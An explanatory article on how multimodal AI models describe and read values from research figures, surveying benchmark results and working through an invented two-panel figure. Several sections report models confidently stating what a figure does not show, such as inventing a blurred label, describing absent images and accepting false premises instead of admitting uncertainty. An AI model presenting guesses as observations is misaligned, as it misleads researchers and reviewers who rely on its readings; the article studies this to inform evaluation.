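# Using multimodal AI to summarise and check figures in research papers: errors, misplaced trust and human review

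## What does it mean for an AI model to profile a research figure?

Figures are the graphs, images and diagrams that present the data in a research paper. They often contain evidence that the prose leaves out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a caption can omit important observations and that the main text may discuss only part of a figure. Since 2023, researchers have been able to give figures to widely available multimodal AI models, which accept both images and text and answer in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

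A figure profile is a structured account of a figure's plot type, axes, comparison groups and their values, any marks of uncertainty such as error bars, and the claim the figure supports. In research on automatic captioning, *LAMP-CAP* (Ng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for the other figures from the same paper, which are given to a model as context.

Readers want such accounts to get through papers faster, and a blind reader may have no other way into a graph. Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, cite an audit of more than 11,000 scientific PDFs in which only 2.4% met basic accessibility criteria. Authors want help drafting legends, the explanatory text under a figure. When Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific figures interpreted by ChatGPT*, tried this on cancer-research figures with GPT-4V, an early multimodal model, the drafts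 were concise but repeated the model's earlier mistakes about colour. Peer reviewers want to know whether figure and text agree. Teams writing systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, want to extract numbers from graphs when the underlying data were never published. A wrong value in a pooled analysis may never be noticed, which makes it much more serious than a wrong colour in a draft legend that an author can fix in a minute.

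### An invented figure

An invented example helps to keep the different jobs apart. It has two panels, the separately labelled parts of a figure.

Panel A is a dose–response curve that plots the percentage of cells still alive against drug concentration, with a solid line for normal cells and a dashed line for mutant cells. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with evenly spaced marks at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 micromolar, so each step to the right multiplies the dose by ten. The solid line falls through 50% halfway between the marks for 1 and 10, and the dashed line does so halfway between the marks for 10 and 100.

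Panel B is a bar chart of the level of a stress protein in untreated cells, at a low dose and at a high dose. The bars reach 40, 52 and 70 units, each with an error bar extending 6 units up and down. According to the caption, these are standard errors from nine experiments. In the text, the imaginary authors write that mutant cells tolerate ten times as much drug as normal cells because they pump it out.

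### Four tasks

Describing a figure is the easiest task to give a model. For the invented figure, the model would have to name the two kinds of plot, identify the logarithmic axis, and match the solid and dashed lines to the right cells. A complete description need not include any measured values.

Reading values is harder. A readout is a value, count or comparison taken from the marks in a figure, such as the dose at which half of the normal cells die. If that dose is halfway between 1 and 10 micromolar on a logarithmic axis, it is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 micromolar. Anyone who treats the axis as linear gets 5.5, which is more than 70% too high but would look reasonable in a table.

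The figure supports the tenfold difference in the paper's claim, since the two lines cross 50% at about 3.2 and 32 micromolar, but neither panel shows whether the cells pump the drug out. *SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally separates these parts of a claim. It splits the claim into central "atoms", such as values, rankings and directions of comparison, and background atoms, such as proposed mechanisms. The claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every central atom and contradicts no background atom. The invented claim passes under that rule, though a reviewer who cares mainly about the proposed cause might want a stricter one.

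The hardest of the four tasks is checking the figure against the text. If the text read "a hundred times as much drug", the paper would contain a figure–text contradiction, a conflict between a figure and its description in the caption or text. A contradiction about the error bars would be harder to spot. Suppose the methods section describes them as standard deviations, but another passage calls them standard errors. A standard deviation measures the spread of individual results, while a standard error measures the uncertainty of their mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. With nine experiments the two differ by a factor of three, so bars of 6 units could mean a standard error of 6 or of 2. The bars look identical either way, so a checker has to notice that the two passages disagree.

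The difficulty of a check also depends on what the user supplies. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) sorts earlier research by whether the model is given the claim, the figure, the fact that an error exists, or none of these. In guided checking, the user names the figure. Someone who asks whether panel A supports a tenfold difference, for example, has already identified both the figure and the claim to check. Unguided checking means reviewing a whole paper with no hint of where to look.

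An early version of the task had a narrower aim. The method in *Every Part Matters* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts of a flowchart or similar diagram, removes those that the text explains, and reports the rest. This finds omissions, but a part that the text explains wrongly would still count as explained.

Accessibility research has a precedent for dividing the work by what an account contains. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, sorted 2,147 sentences about charts into four levels: how the chart is built, its statistics, its visible trends, and its context in the field. Evans and colleagues tested models on the first three levels and left out context because it needs knowledge from outside the figure. A similar boundary separates reading a value from saying what it means for a claim. None of the four levels covers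 checking the figure against the text, so a flawless description of panel A would not reveal that the text misreports it.

The order of difficulty is only a tendency. For example, noticing that a caption mentions a panel C that does not exist is surely easier than reading a dose off a logarithmic axis.

### From image file to answer

Software must first convert the figure into input a language model can process, and the initial step of this conversion often loses detail.

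Journals ask for large images. *Figure Preparation*, the instructions from the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science (AALAS), sets 600 dots per inch for line art and a width of 177.8 millimetres (7 inches) for a double-column figure. A double-column line-art figure is therefore 7 × 600 = 4,200 pixels wide. If the invented figure is half as tall as it is wide, it measures 4,200 by 2,100 pixels.

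Many models work on a smaller copy of the figure. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents a limit of 2,048 pixels on the longer side for GPT-5.2. Shrinking the figure's longer side from 4,200 pixels to 2,048 reduces a gap of 8 pixels to about 4. At 600 dots per inch, 8 pixels is about a third of a millimetre in print. The two curves in panel A could easily run that close together at low doses, where nearly all the cells survive.

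The loss varies from model to model. Under Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for the Claude models, the longer side can be up to 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for earlier ones. Applying the two companies' default rules to the invented figure gives these results:

| Model | Width after resizing (pixels) | An 8-pixel gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,536 | 2.9 |
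| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,568 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 | 4.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4,200 (no resizing) | 8 |

Newer models therefore start from a better copy, and some of the errors researchers measured in older models may have begun at this step.

A figure loses more detail when it is uploaded as part of a page. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the older models' 1,568-pixel limit, but the page exceeds a second limit, on total area, so Claude reduces it to 924 by 1,307. A 7-inch figure on that page is then about 780 pixels wide, and the 8-pixel gap in the original artwork shrinks to 1.5 pixels. Anthropic also converts each page of an uploaded PDF into an image, which it supplies alongside the extracted text. Cropping preserves more detail. Panel A alone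 is 2,100 pixels square, so GPT-5.2's limit would shrink the gap only to 7.8 pixels.

After resizing, the software cuts the image into square patches, 32 pixels on a side in OpenAI's newer models and 28 in Anthropic's. The invented figure, at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, divides into 64 columns and 32 rows of 32-pixel patches. Two lines 4 pixels apart will usually fall in the same patch.

A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the standard design that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, the encoder puts the patch's pixel values in a row and converts them with a formula learned in training. Further layers adjust each vector using the others, so the vector for a piece of dashed line can reflect the legend in the corner. Some models also merge neighbouring features. The open model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compresses each two-by-two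 block of visual features into one token, the unit in which language models process their input. Google's *Media resolution* sets the image allowance for the company's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models directly in tokens, with about 1,120 per image by default and 2,240 at most, and advises users to raise low settings for chart reading.

The caption and the question become tokens too, each standing for a word or part of a word. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) describes how the system joins visual and text tokens into a single sequence. The language model processes the whole sequence and then produces its answer one token at a time, generating a number such as "3.2" in the same way as a word such as "dashed". Unless the model also runs separate software to crop or measure the image, no step in this process measures the figure against its axes.

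### Where an answer comes from

Because everything sits in one sequence, an answer can draw on the pixels, the caption, the user's question or the model's training. If a user asks what the error bars in panel B represent and the model replies "standard errors", that cannot have come from the pixels. It may have come from the caption, a hint in the question, or how common standard errors are in papers of this sort. A reply of "about 3 micromolar" for panel A might be based on the curve, or on a value for a similar drug from the training data. The wording would be the same whatever the source. Wang, Song and colleagues guard against unchecked reliance on the caption by having their system treat what it says about colours and symbols as a hypothesis to test against the image.

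Removing the image is a better way to check whether a model used it than rereading the answer. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, put questions about 540 images to six small open models, among them Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4 Multimodal. The models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it, so most of their correct answers in that test depended on the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found a far smaller drop when they withheld the images from larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on widely used tests. The two results probably differ largely because one set of questions reveals more of the answers than the other. Asadi and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions of missing images with their descriptions of real ones and found no noticeable difference.

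A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as seen in the figure but that the figure does not support. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred the label "Academic Funding" in a chart and asked GPT-5.2 about the blurred spot. It answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart. In an extreme form of hallucination, known as a mirage, the model describes an image it never received.

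The right response to the blurred label would have been to abstain, which means saying that something cannot be read or known instead of answering. Abstaining is not always better, however, and Oamen and colleagues distinguish details that are lost from those that can be recovered from their surroundings. If a smudge covered the "1" on panel A's axis, a model could work it out from the marks for 0.1 and 10 on either side, so declining to answer would be unhelpful. If the smudge covered the only mention of the drug's name, any answer would be a guess. Some systems cannot abstain. Wang, Song and colleagues' system must return either "supported" or "refuted", so a central detail that it cannot read normally counts against the claim.

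Calibration is how closely a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred readouts with 90% confidence, about ninety of them will be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but a poor tool for filling in a data table, though users would know from its reported confidence to check every entry.

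## How accurately do models describe figures and read values from them?

In early 2024, GPT-4V could name almost any common plot and explain its purpose, but it often got the colours wrong. Wang and colleagues found this by testing it on four multi-panel figures from cancer research, which covered gene activity in a blood cancer, existing drugs that might treat lung cancer, the evolution of one patient's tumour, and the DNA around the gene *YY1*. They asked it each set of questions three times, split the replies into single statements and marked each statement true or false.

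More than 85% of GPT-4V's statements about plot type, and of those that drew on biological knowledge, were right for every figure. Fewer than 60% of its statements about colour were right for any figure. Its accuracy at counting depended on how many items there were. It made no counting mistakes on the lung-cancer figure, but only 37.2% of its counts on the tumour-evolution figure were right. Its statements about positions and axis values were 89.3% correct for the gene-activity figure and 53.1% correct for the *YY1* figure, where it also reported purple circles that did not exist.

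Overall accuracy ranged from 95.1% for the gene-activity figure to 64.4% for the lung-cancer figure. The lower score understates how well GPT-4V read the image, because 40–55% of its false statements about that figure came from repeatedly misspelling two gene names, CD27 as CD271 and IKBKB as IKKBK. Without these misspellings, accuracy rises to 79.2%. They would still be bad mistakes to leave in a paper, because CD271 is the name of a different protein and a reader might not notice the error.

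Some errors were mistakes of interpretation that had little to do with vision. One panel plotted EC50, here the dose that kills half of the cancer cells, so a low value means the drug works well. In one of the three runs, GPT-4V took a low EC50 as a sign of resistance and reported the relationship in the panel backwards.

GPT-4V repeated the same earlier mistakes in both its legends and its summaries. Chat systems normally resend the conversation to the model with each new request, so an uncorrected misreading can reappear several replies later in a fluent paragraph.

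Four figures are a small sample, and GPT-4V is long out of date. Newer models do far better on many charts, but they are still better at recognising a plot than at reading its marks.

### Ordinary charts

*CharXiv* (2024), a widely used test by Wang, Xia and colleagues, contains 2,323 charts from research preprints. Its descriptive questions cover basic elements of a chart, and its reasoning questions require combining several elements. In the 1,000-chart portion that the Stanford AIMS Lab uses to compare models, each chart has four descriptive questions, drawn from 19 templates, and one freely worded reasoning question. People answered 80.5% of the reasoning questions correctly.

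Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has extended CharXiv with new material that it keeps out of public view. Its leaderboard gives these scores for four models on both versions:

| Model | Original CharXiv | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

Each model loses between 9 and 12 points on the extension. Some of the drop may be because the original charts have been public since 2024 and could have entered the models' training data. The new questions may also be harder. Models that are up to 2.5 points apart on the original test are within 0.2 points of each other on the extension, so a small lead on the original test is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

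These scores are only loosely comparable with the human 80.5%, so they don't establish that models now read charts better than people do. The human score covers only the original reasoning questions, while Mercor gives a single score per model for a test that it describes as containing both kinds of question. The human score also doesn't mean that a careful scientist misreads one chart in five, because some "errors" in such tests are disagreements with a faulty answer key. The data vendor Surge AI believes that answer-key errors account for many of the remaining misses on older chart tests.

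Models can also score highly by reading values printed on charts as text. *ChartMuseum* (2025) tried to isolate visual reasoning by using artificial charts with questions that could be answered only by looking. As the charts became more crowded, the models' accuracy fell significantly, while people's did not. The models tested were from early 2025. Surge AI reports that several newer ones score above 80% on ChartMuseum's main set of 1,162 questions about real charts.

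### Figures with several panels

Research papers often combine several charts into one figure. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that 30–60% of scientific charts are multi-panel, and in October 2026 they published a test for this format. Their program drew 200 figures, about 41% of them with more than one panel, using line plots, scatter plots, histograms and contour plots. It took axis labels from the vocabulary of scientific papers, added formulas to some and varied the fonts, scales and layout. It also stored the data behind every mark, which gave the researchers an exact answer key.

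Researchers tested smaller and mid-priced models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 families and collected 33,560 usable answers. All the models counted histogram bars well when there were few and tended to undercount when there were many. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku became markedly less accurate at naming the type of plot as panels were added. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed fairly steady, as did GPT-5.4 mini at a high reasoning setting. The models made more errors with vertical axis labels than with horizontal ones, probably because the text runs sideways and a colour scale beside the panel may have its own label.

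To test value reading, Evans and colleagues asked for the mean of the plotted data and scored the reply with a signed error:

error = 2 × (estimate − true value) / (|estimate| + |true value|)

A perfect estimate scores 0, while overestimates score up to +2 and underestimates down to −2. If a model read a mean of 52 as 58, it would score 2 × 6 / 110, or about 0.11. Scores for scatter and contour plots clustered more tightly around 0 than those for histograms. That makes sense because finding the mean from a histogram requires weighting each bar's position by its height, rather than reading a value at one point.

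More reasoning generally improved these estimates but cost more. GPT-5.4 mini at its high reasoning setting was the most accurate overall and cost about $55 for the full set of questions, or roughly one cent each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the second most accurate and cost about $25. GPT-5.4 nano on its default setting was the least accurate and cost less than $1. Even the most expensive of these would cost little for someone checking a few dozen figures.

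None of the test's questions required a model to combine values from different panels, though authors often put panels side by side for that purpose. The artificial figures also lacked the colour conventions and irregular layouts of particular fields. Both omissions probably make the models look more accurate than they would be on figures from real papers. On the other hand, Evans and colleagues did not test the largest models in any of the three families, and those might have scored higher.

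### Specialist charts

Models score much lower on charts that only specialists use. Surge AI's Chartography test consists of 100 tasks that doctors, engineers and other professionals wrote about charts from their own work. The charts include survival curves, wind roses (which show how often the wind blows from each direction) and three-dimensional surface plots. For each task, an expert set the range of answers that a competent reader could reach. On a child growth chart where the intended answer is 100.5 centimetres, anything from 100 to 101 counts as correct. A contour map of wind speeds may allow answers from 140 to 150 miles per hour.

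The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting, got 45% of the tasks right, and most other models got between 10% and 40%. Many errors came after a correct first step. For example, a model would pick the right curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or place a location in the neighbouring contour band. In one flow diagram, every model found the widest stream into a sector but missed the three thin ones beside it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, because the model often carried its first misreading through an otherwise correct calculation.

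Other failures came from a lack of specialist knowledge. One engineering task gave a water flow below the range plotted for the pipe. Standard practice is to use the lowest value on the curve, but most models extended the curve past its end. A similar problem could arise with a dose–response plot in biology. If the survival curve never falls to 50%, the plot gives no measured value for the dose that kills half the test population.

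Surge AI sells data to AI developers and chose operations that it knew were hard for their models, so 45% is not an estimate of accuracy on the average published figure. Models should do much better on a paper full of bar charts, but may not on a survival analysis.

Results are similar for textbook problems in materials science. For *MaterialFigBENCH*, Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) collected 137 problems that a student cannot solve without the accompanying figure. They redrew the figures and replaced the names of many materials with symbols, which makes it harder to answer from memory. ChatGPT-4o solved 32.8% of the problems and ChatGPT-5-thinking solved 55.5%. Each model attempted each problem only once, so chance could easily move either score by four points, but the 22.7-point improvement is clearly too large to be due to chance.

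The improvement was also uneven. On the first 35 problems, which were very hard for most of the models, the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 10. On the other 102, it rose from about 38 to 66. Yoshitake and colleagues also found that a considerable number of correct answers relied on the models' prior knowledge of materials instead of the image. The problems also require physics and arithmetic, so a wrong final answer does not prove that the model misread the figure.

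### Following arrows

Many papers open with a diagram of boxes and arrows that shows how a method works. Models read the words in these diagrams well but are bad at following the arrows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigBench*, tested this with 40,670 questions about 4,352 method diagrams from AI conference papers. (Oamen and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated benchmark.) Models had to read the labels in marked boxes, say whether an arrow joins two boxes, count the arrows at a box, say whether any route leads from one box to another, and name a box's immediate neighbours.

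| Model | Labels | Neighbours | Direct arrow | Arrow count | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 38.6 | 55.8 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.2 | 46.1 | 67.3 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 70.9 | 43.6 | 59.2 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Guessing | – | – | 50.0 | – | 50.0 |

The label and neighbour scores measure how closely the model's text matches the correct text, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. On routes, all three models did little better than a coin toss. Greater size barely helped there, as the route score rose by only 1.0 point between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3.5-VL, while the label score rose by 51.1 points.

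Wu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the models' errors. A simple program that followed automatically extracted arrows answered 65.2% of the route questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for Qwen3.5-VL-27B. The same kind of program answered all of them correctly when it used arrows that people had verified. The reasoning is therefore trivial once the connections are known, and the models were failing to recover those connections from the image.

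A second experiment supports that diagnosis. When software marked the position and direction of the arrows for Qwen3.5-VL-27B, the model's score on direct arrows rose from 59.2% to 70.1% and its score on routes from 50.2% to 56.0%. To check that not just any extra marking would help, the researchers gave a smaller Qwen model randomised arrows, and its scores changed little. An author who wants an AI model to explain a method diagram could therefore try listing the connections in words.

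Diagrams look much easier in *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the best of 12 models answered up to 86% of questions correctly. Its diagrams came mostly from software manuals and online examples, and many of the questions were about charts, geometry and chemistry and did not require following arrows. When asked to redraw the diagrams in code, though, the models scored only 31–57% for reproducing individual elements. A model may need to get only one or two elements right to answer a question, but it needs all of them to redraw a diagram or describe a figure fully.

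### Reading a dose from panel A

A small error of position can do the most harm when a model reads values, particularly from a logarithmic axis. For example, suppose that the dose axis of the invented panel A, which has two survival curves, is 1,600 pixels long in the original artwork. Each tenfold step, or decade, then takes up 400 pixels, with the marks for 1, 10 and 100 micromolar at pixels 800, 1,200 and 1,600.

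To turn a position into a dose, a reader needs two marks with known values, v1 and v2, at positions x1 and x2. The dose at position x is:

v = v1 × (v2 / v1)^((x − x1) / (x2 − x1))

The dashed line for mutant cells crosses 50% at pixel 1,400, halfway between the marks for 10 and 100 on the logarithmic axis. The exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, so the dose is 10 × 10^0.5, or 31.6 micromolar. A linear reading would give 55. The relative error from a linear reading is largest about a third of the way between two marks, where the result is 86% too high.

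A model that recognises the logarithmic scale can still misplace the crossing slightly. On an axis that spans three decades, an error of 2% of the axis length is 0.06 of a decade. Since 10^0.06 is about 1.15, the value is about 15% too high, or 13% too low if the error goes the other way. Panel A spans four decades, so the same 2% error, which is 32 pixels, makes the dose about 20% too high. On a linear axis from 0 to 100, a 2% error is 2 units anywhere on the axis.

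Shrinking the image cannot explain an error of that size. If software reduces the whole figure to 2,048 pixels wide, a decade still covers about 195 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the dose by 1.2%. On the A4 page scan described earlier, a decade covers about 74 pixels, and the same error changes it by only about 3%. A 20% error on the 2,048-pixel copy means the model misplaced the crossing by about 16 pixels. Low resolution can merge two neighbouring curves, but a badly misread dose on a clean curve more likely comes from how the model locates things.

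A model might correctly confirm the paper's claim that mutant cells tolerate ten times as much drug, yet give two doses that are too inaccurate to copy into a table. On a logarithmic axis, the ratio between the doses depends only on the distance between the two crossings. If the model places both crossings 32 pixels too far to the right, both doses are 20% too high but their ratio is still ten. If it places them 32 pixels off in opposite directions, the ratio becomes 14.5 or 6.9.

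Calculations based on a reading can enlarge the error further. One of Yoshitake and colleagues' problems uses a graph showing, on a logarithmic scale, how fast one metal diffuses through another at different temperatures. The slope of the line gives the activation energy, a measure of how strongly diffusion depends on temperature, and extending the line back to zero on the horizontal axis gives a second constant. The experts allowed an uncertainty of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale at each of two points, which puts the activation energy between 185.7 and 198.5 kilojoules per mole, a spread of about 7%. The range for the second constant is more than fourfold, from 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, because calculating it requires extending the line well beyond those two points.

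A single percentage margin is therefore a bad way to grade value reading. In panel A, a reader would have to place the crossing to within about 9 pixels on a 1,600-pixel axis to meet a 5% margin. For a bar of 70 units on a linear scale, the same margin allows an error of 3.5 units, which many people would notice by eye.

### Cropping and measuring

Nearly all the results so far come from models that answered after only looking at the figure. Models can do much better when they have tools to work on the image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores on Chartography with and without tools that let the model crop the image and write and run code in a workspace containing the image file.

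| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

With tools, Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers fell from 57.4% to 13.8%. Access to tools mattered far more than the choice among these models, since the best model led the weakest by 13 points without tools and by only about 3 with them. Anthropic tested its own models, using its own version of the grading and the maximum reasoning setting, so everyday use may produce lower scores. Even so, all three models gained more than 40 points with tools, which is too much for these details to explain.

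Cropping helps because it preserves detail that resizing would lose, and code helps because it can measure positions in the image. For panel A, a short program could find the pixel positions of the axis marks and of the point where the dashed line crosses 50%, then apply the formula above. A person using digitising software follows the same steps, clicking on two known marks on each axis and then on the data points. The model would still have to choose the correct line and notice that the axis is logarithmic, so the code removes only part of the risk of error.

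Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends giving the model access to the raw image and basic image-processing software for dense charts, and adds that a cropping tool alone also helps. A researcher would need to know whether the service they use lets the model do this, and whether the model did so for the figure at hand, because the same model could be right 86% of the time on hard charts in one product and 43% of the time in another.

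Tools don't always improve results. On another Surge AI test, which uses PDFs of professional documents, Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them. Those tasks depend heavily on finding and combining information across pages, and cropping does little to help with that. Bo and colleagues found that when models could search for help and plan several steps, most got better at redrawing diagrams but worse at answering questions about them. Claude Opus 4.6 got better at both.

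Few results are available for the newest models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports many test scores but none for chart reading. The closest test it includes is ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well models find items on a computer screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. Being better at locating small items should also help with charts, especially as GPT-6 Astra can process a large figure without shrinking it, but this is a guess that has yet to be tested. None of the tests above covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which would very likely beat the scores reported here.

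### Extracting data for a meta-analysis

Meta-analysts, who pool the numbers in a systematic review, need to know how far off a model's readings are, whether they tend to be too high or too low, and how the errors compare with those of a person using digitising software on the same figures. The share of correct answers is therefore the wrong measure for them. None of the benchmarks described here includes the comparison with a person using digitising software. Evans and colleagues' signed error comes closest to measuring the size and direction of errors, but they applied it to means that the model had to estimate across a whole plot, and a meta-analyst usually wants the height of a marked bar or point.

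Panel B, the bar chart of stress protein, shows why small reading errors matter. Its bars reach 40 units for untreated cells and 52 for the low dose. If a model reads them as 41 and 51, each value is off by less than 3%, which most graders would accept. But the difference between the groups, which is what a meta-analysis would pool, shrinks from 12 units to 10, or by 17%.

The error bars may matter more than the bar heights. Meta-analysts usually weight each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise studies count for more. In panel B each bar has a standard error of 6 units. Reading both standard errors as 5 would raise the study's weight by 44%. If the model mistook the error bars for standard deviations, it would calculate a standard error of 2 instead of 6 and give the study nine times its correct weight. Cropping the figure does not prevent that mistake,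 because the caption is where the error bars are defined.

Errors that go in random directions partly cancel out across many studies, though they still make the pooled result less certain. Errors that consistently go in one direction, such as the undercounting of histogram bars that Evans and colleagues found, do not cancel out. This is one reason to test a model on a few figures with known data before using it on fifty figures whose data are unavailable.

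Human readings are also uncertain. In one of Yoshitake and colleagues' problems, which involves reading the make-up of two parts of an alloy from a diagram, the experts accepted 15–17% for one part and 41–44% for the other. A model whose readings fell within such ranges would do as well as the figure allows. For a figure like this, it is still best to ask the original authors for their data.

### Descriptions, legends and presentation

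Much of the help that authors want doesn't require a model to measure anything in the figure. By 2024 GPT-4V was already good at naming the type of plot and explaining it, and in Evans and colleagues' test the better of the inexpensive models did this well even for figures with many panels. An explanation of what each axis and symbol normally means can save readers a good deal of time when a plot is unfamiliar.

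Advice on presentation is also useful. Wang and colleagues valued GPT-4V's suggestions to use a palette that colour-blind readers can distinguish, highlight the gene under study and add a key to the symbols. Such advice carries little risk, because the author can immediately see whether a suggestion makes sense and ignore it if it doesn't.

Models have had mixed results when writing figure captions. GPT-4V's drafts captured the main elements but left out the rectangles and dashed lines that highlighted particular regions. In *PaperMind*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models a figure and the paper's introduction and asked for a caption. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 2.39 out of 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.14. These models are old, and the marking was severe because another AI model compared each draft with the published caption, which may well contain details found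 in neither the figure nor the introduction.

Panel B would cause the same problem because the image does not show what its error bars represent. The model will probably draft a decent legend if the author supplies such facts with the image, but otherwise it is likely to omit them or guess.

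## Why do models report things a figure does not show?

If a figure doesn't show what its error bars represent, a model should answer that this can't be determined. Some models usually do this when information is missing, but others almost never do, and being good at describing figures doesn't guarantee that a model will.

Oamen and colleagues tested this on eight models, using 99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts from preprints on machine learning and language technology. They first asked for plain descriptions. GPT-4o compared each description with one by trained annotators and deducted points for errors and omissions. The two best models had similar results. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for its descriptions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2. On 1,000 questions that required counting, arithmetic, comparison or spotting a pattern, Gemini scored 81.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.4%, while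 no other model scored above 58.4%.

However, the description scores are a poor guide to hallucination. People checked 120 descriptions from four of the models and found invented content in 30. GPT-4o flagged only 3 descriptions, 2 of which were among those 30.

### Blurred labels

The difference between the two leading models appeared when Oamen and colleagues blurred a single piece of text in a figure and asked a question that depended on it. They didn't tell the models that anything had changed. In 228 figures, nothing in the surroundings revealed the hidden text, so the right response was to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%. No other model exceeded 19%. (One caption in the paper gives Gemini's rate as 90%, but the abstract and the results table both give 71%.)

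GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. The 96% and the 8% add up to more than 100% because a reply could do both, for example by calling a label obscured and then suggesting what it might be. Across the eight models, only 5–14% of the specific answers were correct.

In another 215 figures, the blurred text could be inferred from its surroundings, so a specific answer was appropriate. Gemini's specific answers were right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2's 59%. GPT-5.2 can evidently make sound inferences from context, but it so rarely mentioned a blur that a user would have little way to tell these inferences from guesses.

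### Questions with a false premise

A user can also unintentionally cause a hallucination by asking a false-premise question, one that assumes something untrue about the figure. For example, a user might ask how significant the difference marked by the asterisk is in panel B, the invented bar chart of a stress protein, when that panel has no asterisk.

Oamen and colleagues asked the models three questions about each figure. One assumed that the figure contained something it did not, such as a benchmark line at a value of 20. Another gave a value 20–30% away from the real one and asked the model to build on it. The third had no false premise but asked for information that the figure did not contain, such as the statistical significance of a difference. A reply scored 1 point for rejecting the premise or declining to answer, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with the question.

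The table gives these scores and those for descriptions, blurred labels and false captions. Scores in the last four columns range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Description | Admits blur | Absent element | Wrong value | Unanswerable | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
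| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Questions about absent elements were the hardest on average, with a mean score of 0.47, compared with 0.52 for wrong values and 0.86 for unanswerable questions. When a user asks for a significance level that the figure does not give, the model can decline because the requested information is missing. But a question about how the results compare with the benchmark line assumes that the line exists, so the model has to challenge something the user did not ask about. Oamen and colleagues liken this to Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 research on eyewitnesses,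 in which a phrase like "the broken headlight" could lead people to remember an object that had never been there. They also chose absent elements that often appear in the type of chart concerned, such as error bars, so general knowledge of charts would favour the false premise.

By the paper's own scores, absent elements were the most effective deception for five of the eight models, not for all eight as the paper claims. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse with wrong values, and Phi-4 did equally badly with both. For every model, there was a much larger gap between these two kinds of question and the unanswerable ones.

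The test prompt included an instruction to say clearly when a question asked about something not in the figure. Few users add such an instruction, so models may accept more false premises in ordinary use than they did in this test.

### False captions

For 100 of the figures, Oamen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the caption so that about 70% of it stayed true and two or three claims became false. The false claims concerned secondary details, such as a minor trend or the order of two neighbouring categories. The models then described each figure with the altered caption provided. Whenever a description mentioned something covered by a false claim, GPT-4o judged whether the description agreed with the caption or with the image.

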